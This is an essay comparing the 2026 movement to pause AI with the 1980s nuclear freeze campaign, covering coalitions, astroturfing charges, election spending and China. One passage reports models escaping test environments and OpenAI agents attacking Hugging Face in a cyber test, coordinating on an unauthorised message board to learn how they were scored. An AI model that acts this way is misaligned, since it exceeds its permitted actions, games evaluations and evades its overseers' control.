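In an article for The Nation adapted from his book *Obsolete*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues for copying the freeze campaign. He thinks people who worry about AI have relied too much on technical proposals and private influence. The freeze let ordinary people into a debate that experts had dominated, and he thinks people can likewise object to what AI companies are doing without understanding the mathematics. He notes that the arsenals eventually shrank by more than 80%, far beyond what the campaign had asked for. He concedes that the freeze had advantages, since nobody could deny the danger and peace groups already existed.

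Stop the AI Race has copied the nuclear freeze campaign's demand that both rivals stop, asking first for an international halt that would include Chinese models and then for a treaty. The nationwide walkout used the campaign's slogan, but its demands were mostly domestic. Organisers wanted an AI freeze until the public had more say over AI, a share of its profits and better protection, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Denver, speakers asked for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). In Boston, the head of the state teachers' union called for "Schools, not screens" (Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026)). Local demands bring in people who would not march for a treaty, but a legislator who hears all of them will have trouble deciding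 what to vote for.

Rothman rejects the whole model, citing Krauthammer's criticism of the nuclear freeze. Krauthammer's complaint about lost American leverage had some force in Europe in 1983, but if Trump is right that the United States is narrowly ahead in AI, a mutual freeze would preserve its lead, and China would have more reason than the United States to refuse. The complaint is much stronger against a freeze that binds only American companies, which is roughly what the walkout asked for.

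On paper, the AI coalition is at least as broad as the one behind the freeze. A March 2026 declaration brought together Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union and several religious groups (Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*). The declaration contains 34 principles, whereas Forsberg had one demand. The groups that organise protests are less varied. Irreplaceable's partners include a nurses' union and several progressive and climate groups but no churches, which were among the freeze's partners.

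Humans First, which calls itself conservative, tried to fill the gap on the right with protests against data centres on 18 July. Townhall's hostile account, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), says Fox News found that five of the protests drew few people. It also relays reports that Humans First started with staff and a loan from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that another campaign, Irreplaceable, has links to the same nonprofit and was offering organisers $2,000 a week. It quotes a critic who called the campaign astroturfing, a paid imitation of a grassroots movement.

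The charge of astroturfing is better documented than Reagan's claim of foreign backing for the nuclear freeze. Undisclosed funding does not make the students who walked out insincere, but it gives opponents an easy way to avoid the argument.

### From opinion to votes

The nuclear freeze campaign put its question on the ballot, so supporters could vote for it without changing party, whereas the walkout offered a petition. So far AI's clearest electoral effect has come through electricity prices. In November 2025 voters in Georgia voted out two Republican members of the commission that regulates the state's power companies, each by more than 20 points, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a prominent issue.

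Both sides have also prepared to spend on elections. The Future of Life Institute announced a campaign of up to $8 million for AI regulation, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, 2026). All five states had Senate elections in 2026. An industry group, Leading the Future, planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on that year's races, and its offshoot prepared advertisements for federal rules in place of state ones (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). Supporters of the nuclear freeze faced a hostile White House, but no industry spent on this scale to defeat their candidates.

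### Whether the 2026 incidents can replace Hiroshima

In their essay published by Minval, Panda and LaRoche argue that AI has had no Hiroshima, and they doubt that the incidents of 2026 can take its place. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models getting out of test environments, but that these incidents are far from most people's lives and have not yet done large-scale damage. They expect them to alarm Washington without creating the lasting pressure that a system of oversight needs.

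The most serious incident AI campaigners could cite was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part and that they coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Several political steps followed within eleven weeks.

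| Date in 2026 | Step | Connection with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI | Weak: Sanders had already called for a halt to new data centres in 2025 |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Direct: the inquiry is about the attack |
| 16 September | Private briefing for members of Congress | Direct: one speaker had investigated it |
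| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Partial: officials had prepared it for Xi's visit |
| 29 September | White House accord | Partial: it also followed later incidents and Amodei's essay |

None of these steps created a binding rule, and the crowds in San Francisco were no larger in September and November than in July. Both facts are consistent with Panda and LaRoche's argument. But after the attack, PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian report. They reached 681 in the week of September when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The numbers are small and come from PauseAI, but they suggest that a plain warning from an insider recruits more people than a technical incident.

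The comparison with Hiroshima may also set the wrong standard. The first test ban came 18 years after the bombing and owed more to fallout and the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis killed very few people, but it frightened the two leaders who could sign an agreement. An AI incident that badly frightened Trump and Xi could matter without any mass movement, though the attack on Hugging Face apparently did not. If the public does come to see AI as a threat, the cause may be military. Research by Social Change Lab, cited by Transformer, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to have that effect.

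### Pressure on one side only

Zack Davis, a former software engineer at the November protest in San Francisco, thinks only a treaty will work, because China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone (enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*). Needing China's agreement is the hardest problem for any campaign in a democracy, since American voters can punish a president who refuses to negotiate but have no such power over Xi.

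Soviet leaders before Gorbachev welcomed protests in the West but suppressed them at home. They funded the World Peace Council, an international body that criticised American weapons but rarely Soviet ones. On 4 June 1982, eight days before the mass march in New York, a few Muscovites founded an independent group to build trust between the Soviet Union and the United States. The police harassed its members, and in August the authorities put one of its founders, the artist Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital. That December the head of the official Soviet Peace Committee, Yuri Zhukov, wrote to Western activists, attacking those who blamed both superpowers equally for the arms race.

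The Soviet Union also had reason to wait while Western protesters tried to stop NATO's missiles, because if they succeeded, it would not have to scrap its own. This is the most serious danger of one-sided pressure, and it would apply to AI if American campaigners demanded a halt regardless of what China did.

Lovely argues that such pressure can still reach the other side. In his account, the movement pushed Reagan towards a softer position, which gave Gorbachev the political room at home to pursue agreements. This is plausible, but it requires a leader who already wants agreements. Gorbachev's predecessors faced larger Western protests than he did and conceded much less.

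China has been even less responsive to foreign campaigners. It denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a fraud in 1963 and exploded its first bomb a year later. In August 1995 Greenpeace activists unfurled a banner against nuclear testing in Tiananmen Square. China detained and expelled them, and carried out another test two days after the protest. It stopped testing in July 1996, shortly before the CTBT opened for signature. Diplomatic pressure and the wish to finish its own test series explain that decision better than protests do.

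Evidence on Chinese public opinion about AI is limited. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population as a whole. The question was about everyday products, and someone can like a chatbot and still fear superintelligence. Respondents may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

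The Chinese government sometimes yields to public pressure. It dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, within weeks of street protests, although the economy and the spread of the virus also contributed to the decision. Job losses could conceivably produce similar anger about AI. But the authorities do not let independent groups organise a national campaign, so a Chinese equivalent of the nuclear freeze campaign is very unlikely. Support for limits on AI has come instead from prominent scientists, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

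How much this asymmetry matters depends on what campaigners demand. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Americans would benefit from rules on testing models and reporting incidents even if China adopted none, and such rules would do little to weaken the US position in a race. The value of a long halt to training, however, depends on China stopping too. Campaigners who want a halt would therefore do better to demand that Washington offer China a mutual one than to demand that it stop alone.
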